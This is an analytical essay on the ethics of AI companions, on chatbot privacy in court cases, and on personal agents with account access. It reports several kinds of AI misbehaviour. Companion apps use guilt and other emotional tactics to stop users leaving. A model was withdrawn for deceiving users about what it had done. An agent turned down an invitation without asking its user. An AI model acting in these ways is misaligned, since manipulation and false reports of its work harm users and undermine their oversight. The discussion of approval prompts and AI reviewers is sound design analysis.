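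Nearly two thirds of the participants did not take the second survey, mostly because about 60% of the original group had left the recruitment website. But heavy users and people with higher well-being were also less likely to return. If the study disproportionately lost heavy users with high well-being, the link between heavy use and low well-being would look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully replace the missing data.

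A more serious weakness is that the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with chatbot use and well-being. They therefore can't tell whether talking to characters led people to see less of their friends, or the reverse. Engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later.

The estimated effect was also small. People whose use was one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ) more intense than average spent about 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. A difference of one standard deviation in time with others went with a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations in well-being. Multiplying the two figures gives an effect on well-being of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. An average effect this small is compatible with serious harm to a few people and none to most.

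In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were purely storytelling. In 63% of the conversations, the user did something at least once that the researchers associate with excessive emotional reliance, such as repeatedly seeking reassurance or deferring to the companion's judgment. Twelve conversations (10.5%) showed signs of actual harm.

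Both figures are easy to misread. A long chat history counts in full even if it contains only one such message, and fewer than one in ten of the users' messages were of this kind. The donors were volunteers, and the conversations date from 2023 to 2025, so many involved older models. On the other hand, a transcript records only what the user typed, so it may not show, for example, that a man has stopped answering his brother's calls.

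Surveys cover many more people but give the weakest evidence about causes. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that a third had used AI as a companion, and that those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most companion users must have had one too, contrary to the usual picture of them as friendless. Companion use was far more common than in the Pew survey of American adults. Age probably explains part of the gap, and differences in how the surveys defined companionship may also contribute.

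### Attracting the lonely or displacing people

Using AI companions could be linked to loneliness even if companions had no effect on it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and 40% of the lonely ones use a companion, compared with 10% of the others. Then 80 of the 160 users (50%) would be lonely, compared with 120 of the 840 non-users (14%), even though using a companion made nobody lonelier.

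To show that AI companions displace human contact, researchers would have to find that a person sees less of others after starting to use one than they otherwise would have. They could measure people's contact with others before they install an app and at short intervals afterward. A better study would recruit people who want a companion, give half of them access immediately and make the rest wait. If contact fell only in the group with access, earlier loneliness could not explain the drop. If companions were the cause, contact should also recover when people stop using them.

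The retirement of GPT-4o was an opportunity to test whether chatbot companions displace time with people, because OpenAI, rather than users, chose the date. If they do, users who lost a companion might have spent more time with others in the following weeks. Lai and Wu studied what users posted, which isn't enough to determine whether this happened.

It also matters what a companion displaces. In a 2025 survey of American teenagers that De Freitas cites, a third had at some point chosen an AI over a person for an important or serious conversation. These conversations displace ones with people, but a boy who tells a chatbot that he thinks he is gay before he tells his parents may be choosing well. Time with a companion may also replace time with a friend or time watching television. The Replika trial suggests that using a companion doesn't usually make people lose friends within three weeks,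 while the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that AI can displace some contact with other people. For long-term users of companions, the evidence is consistent with displacement but doesn't establish it.

Chatbots might help some users gain contact with other people. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Fortune (2026), thinks that people who are socially excluded or neurodivergent could use a friendly chatbot to practise social skills. In the survey of teenagers, 18% had practised social interactions with an AI companion. Little is known yet about whether this practice carries over to interactions with people, and a chatbot that never gets bored or offended may teach some of the wrong lessons.

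### Apps that make it hard to leave

When a user leaves a companion app to see her friends, the app may pressure her to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six popular companion apps replied to 1,200 farewells. In 37% of cases, the reply used an emotional tactic to keep the conversation going, and five of the six apps did this. Some replies made the user feel guilty ("I exist solely for you, remember?"). Others hinted at something she would miss, or described the character grabbing her wrist.

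GPT-4o wrote the users' side of these conversations, which were only a few messages long, although the researchers call the farewells real. The audit is good evidence of how the apps behaved in 2025, but it doesn't show how often actual users got such replies. Many people do say goodbye to chatbots, which gives the apps a chance to reply this way. In three collections of real conversations, 12% to 23% contained a goodbye, and the share rose with the length of the conversation.

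The tactics worked in experiments with 3,300 American adults. People engaged up to 14 times as much after a manipulative reply to their goodbye as after a neutral one. The increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because people who have just said goodbye normally do very little more. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment. They also became more likely to say they would leave the app for good, so the tactics may not even help the company in the long run.

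These companies may never have decided to use guilt. A model trained on fiction and romantic dialogue will have learned that lovers plead, and other users wrote many of the characters on such platforms. If so, the companies deserve less blame for the first such message, but no less for leaving the behaviour in place while they earn money from longer sessions. Of the four standards, these replies most plainly violate autonomy. They appeal to a need that the chatbot almost certainly doesn't have, so they give the user no reason to stay that she would still accept after thinking about it.

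De Freitas suggests that guilt works because people want to give care as well as receive it. A user who leaves gives up her own comfort and also seems to abandon someone in distress. He predicts that the most attached users will be the easiest to hold with guilt, and that some will withdraw from other people because they are giving their care to the companion. Neither prediction has much evidence yet, but if true, they would explain how a considerate person could come to neglect her family for a program.

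(Some legislatures have responded to companion apps, partly because of lawsuits over the deaths of young users. A later case takes up those rules.)

### Attachment without dependence

Being attached to a chatbot is different from depending on it in a harmful way. De Freitas lists the usual signs of attachment: a person wants to be near someone or something, is upset to lose it, turns to it for comfort, and draws enough security from it to go out and do other things. People are attached in this way to parents, spouses and dogs, and this isn't usually considered a disorder. Nguyen and colleagues accept that affection for an AI can be meaningful. They think problems start when reliance becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy.

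By this standard, grief over GPT-4o was not in itself a sign of dependence, and the number of hours spent talking to a chatbot isn't a reliable guide either. A housebound man who talks to a companion for two hours and then rings his daughter may be better off than someone who talks for twenty minutes and rings nobody because of it. The attachment does some people a great deal of good. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 mentioned without being prompted that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Telling such a person that her companion isn't a real friend could be dangerous, even though it is true.

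The last mark on De Freitas's list is the most useful for the woman, although he concedes that it has the weakest evidence in AI companions. The chatbot is helping her marriage if she uses it at night to work out what she wants to say to her husband and then says it. But if talking to it makes the marriage bearable enough that she never says anything, it may be harming the marriage, however much better she feels. This risk should be taken seriously because, in the earlier experiment, a flattering chatbot left people feeling that they had already talked a problem through.

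She can learn more about her own case by stopping for two weeks, as the ChatGPT users did, than from any of these studies. She could notice whether she talks more to her husband or her sister, or just goes to bed unhappy, and whether stopping is much harder than she expected. If she goes back to the chatbot, she can close the app without answering any message urging her to stay. She should also copy out anything she would be sorry to lose, since the company may change the chatbot next month.

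## Telling a chatbot secrets and recording other people

In 2025 Bradley Heppner, a financier from Dallas, learned that federal prosecutors were investigating him for fraud. His lawyers hadn't suggested it, but he used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him write reports on what the government might charge him with and how he could respond. When FBI agents searched his home that November, they took about 31 documents that recorded these exchanges. His lawyers argued that the prosecutors had no right to read them.

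In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect Heppner's chats with Claude. The privilege keeps confidential conversations between clients and lawyers out of court, and Claude is not a lawyer. Heppner also could not expect confidentiality, because he had accepted a privacy policy that let Anthropic train on his chats and pass data to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff thought the case might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. Because they had not, Rakoff also refused to protect the chats as work product, a separate legal category for material prepared for a lawsuit.

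A jury convicted Heppner of four charges in May 2026. In October the court postponed his sentencing, and he reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG’s Heppner hires Puff Daddy’s attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

The agents found the documents in Heppner's house, so the case does not show that Anthropic hands over chats on request. But part of Rakoff's reasoning also applies to people who aren't being prosecuted, since the woman who talks to a chatbot about her marriage at night has probably accepted similar terms. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in something his lawyers told him in confidence, he gave up the privilege "just as if he had shared it with any other third party".

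### What other judges decided

According to the law firm Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?*, courts issued at least eight opinions on such questions in about four months, and several judges disagreed with Rakoff. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand over her AI material. It reasoned that programs such as ChatGPT are "tools, not persons", so using one reveals nothing to an opponent. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado held that people can reasonably expect some privacy from these tools even though they know that a company collects what they type. In *Assini v Hayward* (2026), the New York judge Rhonda Fischer found this persuasive and blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT records. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026)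 reports that in June a Texas judge also declined to follow Rakoff. He read the disputed ChatGPT conversations in private and protected most of them.

The Texas Lawbook points out that the judges were partly answering different questions. Rakoff ruled that the material wasn't work product at all, because no lawyer had asked for it. The courts in Michigan and Colorado ruled that typing work product into a chatbot doesn't forfeit the protection. Rakoff and the Colorado court do disagree about confidentiality, since he thought a user could expect none and the court thought she could expect some.

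These rulings all came from trial courts, whose decisions do not bind other courts, and the ones in users' favour protected people who were preparing a lawsuit. Those favourable rulings would do little to help the woman if she and her husband divorced and his lawyer asked for what she had told the chatbot about her drinking. Such requests are no longer unusual. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report on "a growing number of Americans" whose private chats have become public in court.

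### Conversations in somebody else's lawsuit

A user's chats can also become evidence in a case that has nothing to do with her. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to see what ChatGPT had produced for its users. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025).

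The order to preserve chats covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not those that large companies and universities buy, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats after 26 September 2025. It still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). So an American who deleted a chat in June 2025 could not be sure it was gone by the end of the year.

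The publishers also wanted to read chats. They first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and later settled for a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample, and in January 2026 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that the judges considered users' privacy but found it sufficiently protected by the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the data. Stein contrasted the chats with secretly recorded phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

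OpenAI held tens of billions of such logs. If the pool contained 20 billion conversations and the sample was random, the plaintiffs received one in every thousand, and someone with 200 conversations in the pool had about an 18% chance of having at least one handed over. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these as recently discovered and anonymous.

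The publishers had a fair reason to refuse OpenAI's search, since it would have let the defendant decide which evidence counted. A lawyer looking for copied newspaper articles has no interest in users' marriages. But removing names does not always disguise a story. The sister could recognise a long account of a quarrel over a cancelled morning of childcare, whatever the software had blacked out. OpenAI presents its resistance as a defence of its users, and it may well be, but OpenAI also benefits as a defendant if its opponents see fewer logs.

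### Five parts of a confession

Stein and Rakoff both gave weight to users having shared their words willingly. On this view, privacy mostly means keeping things to oneself, and a person who tells a company her secret has little left to protect. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks this misdescribes what people care about. They share private information all the time and object only when it is passed on in ways that break the norms of the setting where they shared it. A patient wants her doctor to tell the surgeon about her heart condition but would be appalled if he told her employer. Nissenbaum calls respect for these norms contextual integrity.

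In her terms, a flow of information has a subject, a sender, a recipient, a type of information and a condition on which it is shared, such as a promise of confidence. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Suppose the woman confesses that she has been drinking alone most evenings since her husband's depression returned.

| | To her doctor | To a friend | To a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
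| Subject | She and her husband | She and her husband | She and her husband |
| Sender | She | She | She |
| Recipient | The doctor and others who treat her | The friend | The company, and anyone it shares data with |
| Type of information | Medical history | A personal secret | Customer data that happens to include medical history |
| Condition of transfer | Professional confidentiality, with legal exceptions | An unspoken promise not to repeat it | Terms of service that the company can revise |

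The friend is in some ways the riskiest choice, because she knows the husband and no law stops her from talking. A person who mainly fears gossip therefore has a good reason to prefer the chatbot. But the friend will forget most of the details and would risk the friendship by talking, while the chatbot's company keeps the exact words. The doctor also keeps a record, and may have to disclose what she was told if somebody is in danger, but she can lose her licence for using that record to sell things.

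The mismatch is worst when a chatbot offers what sounds like therapy under the privacy terms of a shopping site. Mussgnug (2025), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, cites a 2022 Mozilla Foundation report that called mental health apps' data collection a "data harvesting bonanza". He adds that the authorities do not enforce American health privacy law against such systems. He uses the case to argue that people can criticise AI without first developing a new ethics for it, because therapists long ago worked out rules for handling what patients tell them.

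For Nissenbaum, breaking an established norm is a warning sign, not proof that something is wrong. Old norms can be bad, and a new practice may replace them if it better serves the purposes of the setting. If the woman could tell a doctor about the drinking only after practising on a chatbot, the new flow of information would have served the purpose of health care. It is hard to see how using the same confession to choose her advertisements would serve it.

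### Where the words go

What happens to a secret told to a chatbot depends on the company and the user's settings. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days unless it had legal or security reasons to keep them. Google warned users of its Gemini chatbot that human reviewers read some conversations, and it kept the reviewed ones for up to three years, even if the user had deleted them. It first separated these conversations from the user's account, but that protects users less if they typed their names in the chat.

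Companies may also train new models on the chats. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of six large American developers in 2025 and concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and that some kept them indefinitely. The policies describe what the companies reserved the right to do, which may be more than they did. Most of the companies let users opt out of training. That autumn, Anthropic began asking its users to choose whether to allow it, and it keeps chats for up to five years if they do. A model seldom repeats a sentence that appeared only once in its training data, so the risk that it will reveal any one confession is small, but the user can't withdraw the confession once the model has been trained on it.

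An assistant's memory can also expose secrets within a household. An assistant that stores facts about its user can bring them up in a conversation about something else, and in ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it. If the woman's son borrowed her account to ask about 1914, the assistant could mention her evenings and reveal to him what she had not told her husband. The information would have moved from one part of her life to another against her wishes, even though no outsider had seen it.

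Advertising gives companies a reason to want users to share personal information. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, though it said it would leave out topics such as health and religion. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and said that they would not affect the answers and that it would not sell conversations to advertisers. Advertising helps pay for access for people who can't afford a subscription, and showing an advertisement for running shoes to someone who asked about running shoes wrongs nobody. But even if a company doesn't sell conversations, an advertiser who asks to reach people with a certain interest learns that whoever clicks probably has it. Sensitive topics are also hard to exclude, since a woman who asks for alcohol-free wine, a sleep aid and a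 late-night pharmacy has revealed a good deal about her health without mentioning it.

She can turn off training and memory and delete what she regrets saying. These steps limit what the company does with her words, but the preservation order showed that they may not keep those words from a court.

### Getting used to sharing

People seem to become comfortable with all this quickly. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One remembered nothing from day to day, one received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand.

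Before and after the five days, participants rated how acceptable it was for people to use AI in various ways. Their acceptance of sharing intimate information with AI rose by an average of 0.744 points, a moderate change of about half a standard deviation. Acceptance of friendship and of emotional care each rose by a little under half a point, and acceptance of seeking advice rose by 0.17. The increase for advice may have been smaller because more people approved of it from the start.

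Neither personalised version measurably changed how acceptable people found intimate sharing, how close they felt to the chatbot, how deep they thought their conversations were or how much they regretted what they had told it. But the number of personal details in their messages grew faster among people whose chatbot remembered them. At the estimated rates, someone in that group gave about one more detail in the fifth conversation than in the first, compared with 0.6 more for someone whose chatbot forgot. This analysis was exploratory, and the difference in the overall averages (3.34 details against 3.04) just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. If this finding holds up, memory may lead people to reveal more without noticing, which would make their own sense of how much they share unreliable.

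Every group used AI, so the study can't show that using it caused the shift in acceptance. Answering the same questions twice or spending five days in paid conversation about relationships might have contributed. Participants also knew they were in a study, and research carries protections that a commercial chatbot may lack. If they became comfortable sharing under those conditions and then shared as freely with an app that shows them advertisements, they would be applying the norms of one setting to another.

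If the shift is real and widespread, sharing secrets with chatbots might seem to have become acceptable because people accept it. Contextual integrity starts from existing norms, so it might seem to offer no grounds for objecting. Privacy norms do change in this way. Many people once disliked the idea of an answering machine recording their voice, and hardly anyone minds now.

Nissenbaum's test requires a new practice to serve the purposes of the setting, not just to be accepted. Five days of pleasant conversation can teach people that a chatbot is helpful and does not scold them, which is relevant, but not how long the company stores their words or who might demand them, because nothing in the conversation changes when a reviewer opens the file. Similarly, a driver who goes without a seat belt for a year becomes more comfortable without learning anything about crashes. The better test is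 whether people would still accept the practice after learning what happens to their words, and nobody asked the participants that.

Courts may also read the habit of telling an AI intimate things in opposite ways. Someone who says the habit is fine could mean that she no longer cares who knows these things, or that she trusts the AI to keep them private. Stein took voluntary sharing as a reason for weaker protection, while the Colorado court thought people's expectation of privacy was reasonable. A shift in norms among users doesn't show which reading is right, or what the husband thinks, since he hasn't used the chatbot.

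### Telling a chatbot about other people

A woman who tells a chatbot about her husband's depression is sharing his secret with a company, and he did not agree to that. He can't opt out of having the information used for training or ask for its deletion, because he doesn't know the company has it.

A woman who describes her husband to a chatbot does not wrong him merely by doing so. People have always talked about their spouses to friends, priests and advice columnists, and a rule requiring his permission would leave her unable to get help with the problems he causes. Such a rule would mainly benefit violent husbands. She does owe him some care about how much she shares and in what form. To get advice, she needs to say that a man in his forties is depressed and has stopped talking at dinner, but she rarely needs to include his name, his employer or the letter from his psychiatrist.

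Pasting in other people's words deserves more hesitation than describing them. If a friend sends the woman a long message about her miscarriage and the woman gives it to a chatbot to find out how to reply, the company receives the friend's exact account, which she wrote for one reader. The woman could get nearly the same advice by asking how to comfort someone after a miscarriage. (An agent with access to her inbox would see all such messages without anyone choosing to paste them, a problem for the next case.)

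### Notetakers and smart glasses

A recording lacks even the limited filtering that happens when a user retells what someone said. AI notetakers join video calls, record them, and send out a transcript and summary. Smart glasses can film whatever their wearer looks at and answer questions about it. In both cases, the user agrees to the company's terms, but the people around her usually do not.

American federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. About a dozen states, including California, require everyone's consent for at least some private conversations. In Germany, secretly recording someone's private speech can be a crime. These rules suited tape recorders reasonably well because the owner kept the tape, but an AI notetaker also sends the recording to a company.

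Justin Brewer, a Californian, sued the notetaking company Otter.ai in August 2025, alleging that it recorded him without his consent. According to his complaint, he had no Otter account when its software recorded a video call he was on. He also alleges that the company sought permission from hosts but not from other participants, then used recordings to train its systems. In its terms, Otter told customers to obtain any permission they needed. Much depends on whether courts treat such a company as the host's tape recorder or as another listener. Some federal judges in California have asked whether the company is able to use the recording for its own purposes. That seems the right question, because this ability distinguishes a company from a tape recorder. The same question would be useful in the dispute over privilege, because calling ChatGPT a mere tool ignores what OpenAI may do with users'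 words.

Even lawful recording can be inconsiderate. An employee who thinks aloud in a small meeting expects her half-formed idea to be forgotten, and she will speak differently if a searchable transcript may reach her manager. But a deaf colleague may need live captions to follow the meeting, and glasses that describe a room can give a blind man some independence. A flat ban would take these benefits away, and the software can often give most of the help without storing anything. Captions, for example, can disappear once people have read them.

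A decent host would ask permission to record before the call starts, and tell people where the recording goes and when she will delete it. Asking "does anyone mind?" once the software is running gets very little real consent, especially when a boss is asking her staff. She could let people object privately beforehand, without having to give a reason, and take notes by hand if anyone does. The person who wants the recording should bear the inconvenience, because the others came only to talk.

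People wearing camera glasses in a café cannot ask everyone there for permission to record. Some glasses show a small light when they record, which is useful, but many bystanders will not know what it means, and they cannot tell from it what happens to the footage. In 2024 two Harvard students connected a pair of Meta's glasses to face recognition software and public databases, and could find strangers' names and addresses within minutes. A stranger who accepts that people may glance at her on a train has not agreed to be identified this way. Wearers can reasonably film their own children in a park, but they should take the glasses off in changing rooms and waiting rooms, and at a friend's kitchen table if the friend is about to confide in them.

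### A privilege for conversations with AI

In June 2025, during the fight over the preservation order, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an "AI privilege", so that talking to an AI would be more like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. The argument for it, as for other privileges, is that people need to speak candidly to get good help and won't if an opponent may read every word. A further argument is that people who can't pay a professional may have only a chatbot to turn to.

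Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) argue in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* that Rakoff's ruling is flawed and threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide. Under the ruling as they read it, a defendant who used an AI translator could lose his privilege. Rakoff left room for privilege when a lawyer directs a client to use AI, but that would not help a client who decides on her own to translate a letter. His reasoning also treats similar people differently. He suggested that confidential notes a client writes for his lawyer have a stronger claim to protection than Heppner's reports, which resembled such notes except that Heppner had first shared their substance with Claude.

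Rakoff drew on Ira Robbins's article *Against an AI Privilege*, which holds that every recognised privilege rests on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who has duties to the client and faces discipline for breaking them. If the purpose is to let the client speak freely, it is not obvious why the relationship must be human. The point about duties is harder to answer. Lawyers and doctors can keep secrets from the courts partly because they accept strict limits on their own use of them. A chatbot company that trains on confessions and reserves the right to share them has not accepted those limits, though a legislature could impose them.

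Any privilege also hides evidence from people who need it. In the woman's divorce, it would keep her husband from obtaining what she told the chatbot about her drinking, but it would also protect him if he had asked a chatbot how to hide his savings from her. Existing privileges have an exception for clients who seek help with a crime or fraud, but the other side has to suspect the fraud before invoking it. The company would also benefit if it could use its customers' privilege to withhold logs in lawsuits against itself. A privilege alone would not stop a company from using those secrets for advertising.

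A narrower protection would avoid most of these problems by covering only conversations that would be privileged with a professional, such as those seeking legal or medical help. It would belong to the user and apply only if the company kept such conversations out of training and advertising. The main practical difficulty is sorting the messages, because people ask for recipes and make confessions in the same conversation. The Texas judge did this by reading them in private, which is slow but possible. The case for protecting every exchange with an AI is much weaker, because most exchanges resemble web searches or diary entries, which have no general privilege either.

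### Keeping the conversation at home

Even without a new law, a user can keep her chats from a provider by running a model on her own laptop. This can prevent the provider from having people review the chats, training on them or using them for advertising, and can leave it with no chats for a newspaper to demand. If Heppner had done this, Rakoff's argument that he had shared his thoughts with a third party would have been weaker. But the program still would not have been a lawyer, and the agents who searched his house would have taken the laptop.

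Models small enough for a laptop are generally weaker than those companies run, and setting one up takes some skill. Businesses can instead buy accounts whose contracts bar the provider from training on their data. In *Morgan*, the court allowed the parties to put confidential documents only into AI tools with such terms. It acknowledged that this excluded most cheap consumer products and could disadvantage people without lawyers. Baker Donelson advises clients to buy the better terms. People who confide in a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist are unlikely to follow that advice, so local models would do more good if developers made them as easy to install as any other app.

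A local model would keep the woman's chats from the company, but her husband could still open the laptop and read them. If she keeps using her current chatbot, she can turn off training and memory and leave out his name. Either way, she should tell her doctor about the drinking, since the doctor can treat her and has a duty to keep it confidential.

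## Giving a personal agent access to one's accounts

A woman has a doctor's appointment on Thursday at four to talk about her drinking. On Tuesday, her manager schedules a meeting for the same time. Moving the appointment would take ten minutes on the phone, and the clinic charges $40 for late changes. A personal agent connected to her email, calendar and payment card could move the appointment and pay the fee while she works.

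The chatbots in the earlier cases mostly gave her text, which she could use or ignore. An agent acts on her behalf, and if it cancels her four o'clock appointment on Thursday, the clinic may have given the slot to someone else by the time she checks what it did.

### What Dots and Muse may do

OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 for subscribers to its $100 monthly plan, and extended them to the $20 plan on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). Each runs on a computer at OpenAI, so it keeps working when the user's laptop is shut. Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, in September too. It can order groceries or phone customer service for its user (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026).

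Both companies want their agents to take initiative. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", for example by noticing that a television the user bought recently is now $300 cheaper. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026), an early tester, describes how his Dot warned him that a new flight time would clash with a meeting request he hadn't read. Another tester's Dot turned down a radio show because the date conflicted with his schedule, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A warning leaves the choice to the user, but if an agent sends a refusal without asking, the user loses the chance to move the other engagement instead.

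How often a Dot asks for approval depends on the task and the user's settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps, from asking before it reads anything to acting without any approval. For websites, the user approves a login once and the Dot stays signed in until the session expires, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). OpenAI designed Dots to ask before making a payment or a booking, and the user has to change passwords and transfer money herself. In the United States, a Dot can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which shows the user the items, the total and the card, then requires a check such as a fingerprint. Muse also needs approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

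These purchase checks may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that OpenAI expects people to eventually leave purchases entirely to the agent, within limits on spending, category or time.

Users can undo less than they might expect from the controls. They can pause or delete a Dot, sign it out of a website and read a log of its actions, but Xcelcor notes that they can't view or delete its individual memories. They also can't take back an email it has sent. Card holders keep their usual protection if, for example, an item arrives broken. But Wallet records what the user allowed the agent to buy, which would make it harder for her to argue that she never wanted the item.

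She should also be careful about relying on the agent's own account of what it did. The day before it unveiled Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. Dots launched on a different model, which OpenAI considers much better behaved. Still, an email from the clinic is better evidence that the appointment has moved than a message from the agent.

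### One errand, step by step

Suppose she types "Move my doctor's appointment on Thursday, I have a meeting" and goes back to work.

| Step | What the agent has to guess | What it reveals | What it commits her to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads her calendar and email | Whether the meeting matters more than the appointment | Her messages, and other people's, to the company | Nothing yet |
| Contacts the clinic | Whether to give a reason | That she has a meeting, or a good deal more | Giving up Thursday at four |
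| Accepts a new time | How long she can wait | When she is free | Turning up, or paying again |
| Pays the fee | Whether the change is worth $40 to her | Her payment details, unless it uses a substitute card number | $40 |
| Updates the calendar | Who ought to know | The appointment, to anyone who shares the calendar | Whatever others plan around it |

The first guess is the most important and the easiest to miss. A friend who knew it had taken her months to make this appointment might ask whether the manager could move the meeting instead. An agent that simply follows the instruction may book the next free slot, three weeks away, and help her delay something she was already inclined to put off. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, to ask them to work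 out the purpose of an instruction before applying it. That helps only if the agent has some sign of the purpose, and she told it why she wanted to move the appointment but not why she had made it.

The Spec also covers what an agent may reveal. In one of its examples, a user has told ChatGPT in confidence that she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should leave out the pregnancy. By the same reasoning, the agent should tell the clinic only that its user has a conflict. The calendar is the greater risk, because an entry reading "alcohol, Dr Shah" on a calendar she shares with her family would reveal to her husband and son what she has not told either of them.

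She will probably have to honour the commitments. Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which software can form a contract for its user even if no person reviewed what it did.

### Why approving every step fails

As a safeguard, the agent could ask her before each of the five steps. She would then see the new date before accepting it and could object to the calendar entry. This works well for one errand, but an agent that handles her whole inbox might ask her dozens of times a day, and she would soon press "allow" without reading the requests.

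People get used to warnings very quickly. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found in a 2015 brain-scanning study that people's visual response to a computer security warning dropped sharply the second time they saw it. Figures on agents are harder to interpret. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of permission requests. Such numbers don't prove critics' claim that nobody reads approval prompts, because careful people would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. OpenAI has a second AI review its own programming agent's requests, and boredom can't explain why that reviewer approves around 99% of them. To show that people approve by habit, researchers would have to include harmful requests and count how many of them users approve.

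Even without that experiment, simple arithmetic supports asking less often. Suppose an agent makes 30 requests a day, or 900 a month, and three of them are mistakes. If the woman properly reads one request in ten, she will catch a mistake about once every three months. If the agent instead asks only twice a day, she reads nine requests in ten, and two of the three mistakes are among those it brings her, she will catch nearly two a month. The numbers are invented, but at these reading rates she would catch more mistakes than before even if the agent brought her only slightly more than one in nine of them.

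Experienced users seem to make this change on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They had apparently stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. Programmers can do this because they understand the work and often have it on screen. The woman is in a meeting while her agent talks to the clinic, so she can't see when to interrupt it.

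### Limits by cost, reversibility and effect on others

If the agent should ask only sometimes, somebody has to decide when.

A spending limit is the simplest rule, and the easiest for a company to enforce. A user who lets her agent spend up to $50 without asking knows roughly how much money she can lose, provided the limit applies to each week rather than each purchase. But money is a poor measure of harm in most of what an agent does. An email costs nothing and can end a friendship, and on this errand the $40 fee is probably the least important item in the table.

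Reversibility is a better guide, because she can correct a mistake if the action can be undone. It would also require few interruptions. Anthropic estimated in the same study that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its service were irreversible. But much of that work was programming, where earlier versions of a file are usually easy to restore. An agent that answers email takes an irreversible action every time it sends a message. It may also misjudge what it can undo. For example, it can move an appointment back only until another patient takes the original slot.

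The effect on other people is the hardest limit to define. Almost any errand involves someone else, so an agent that asked before every contact would again flood the user with requests. This limit is also the most likely to be left out when only the user and the company set the rules. OpenAI gives extra review to actions that affect another service, expose sensitive information or are hard to undo. These criteria mostly protect the user. OpenAI lists sending a message as an example, so the review would cover many messages to other people, but the criteria don't include whether the recipient would mind.

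A sensible arrangement would let the agent read, search and draft freely, but have it ask before sending anything the user can't take back. The user could then relax this rule for particular recipients, so that the agent could send a plumber a question about an invoice without approval but would still need approval to write to the user's sister, manager or doctor. Spending limits are a useful backup if the approval step fails. Dots already allow some of this. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and a separate check before a Dot acts.

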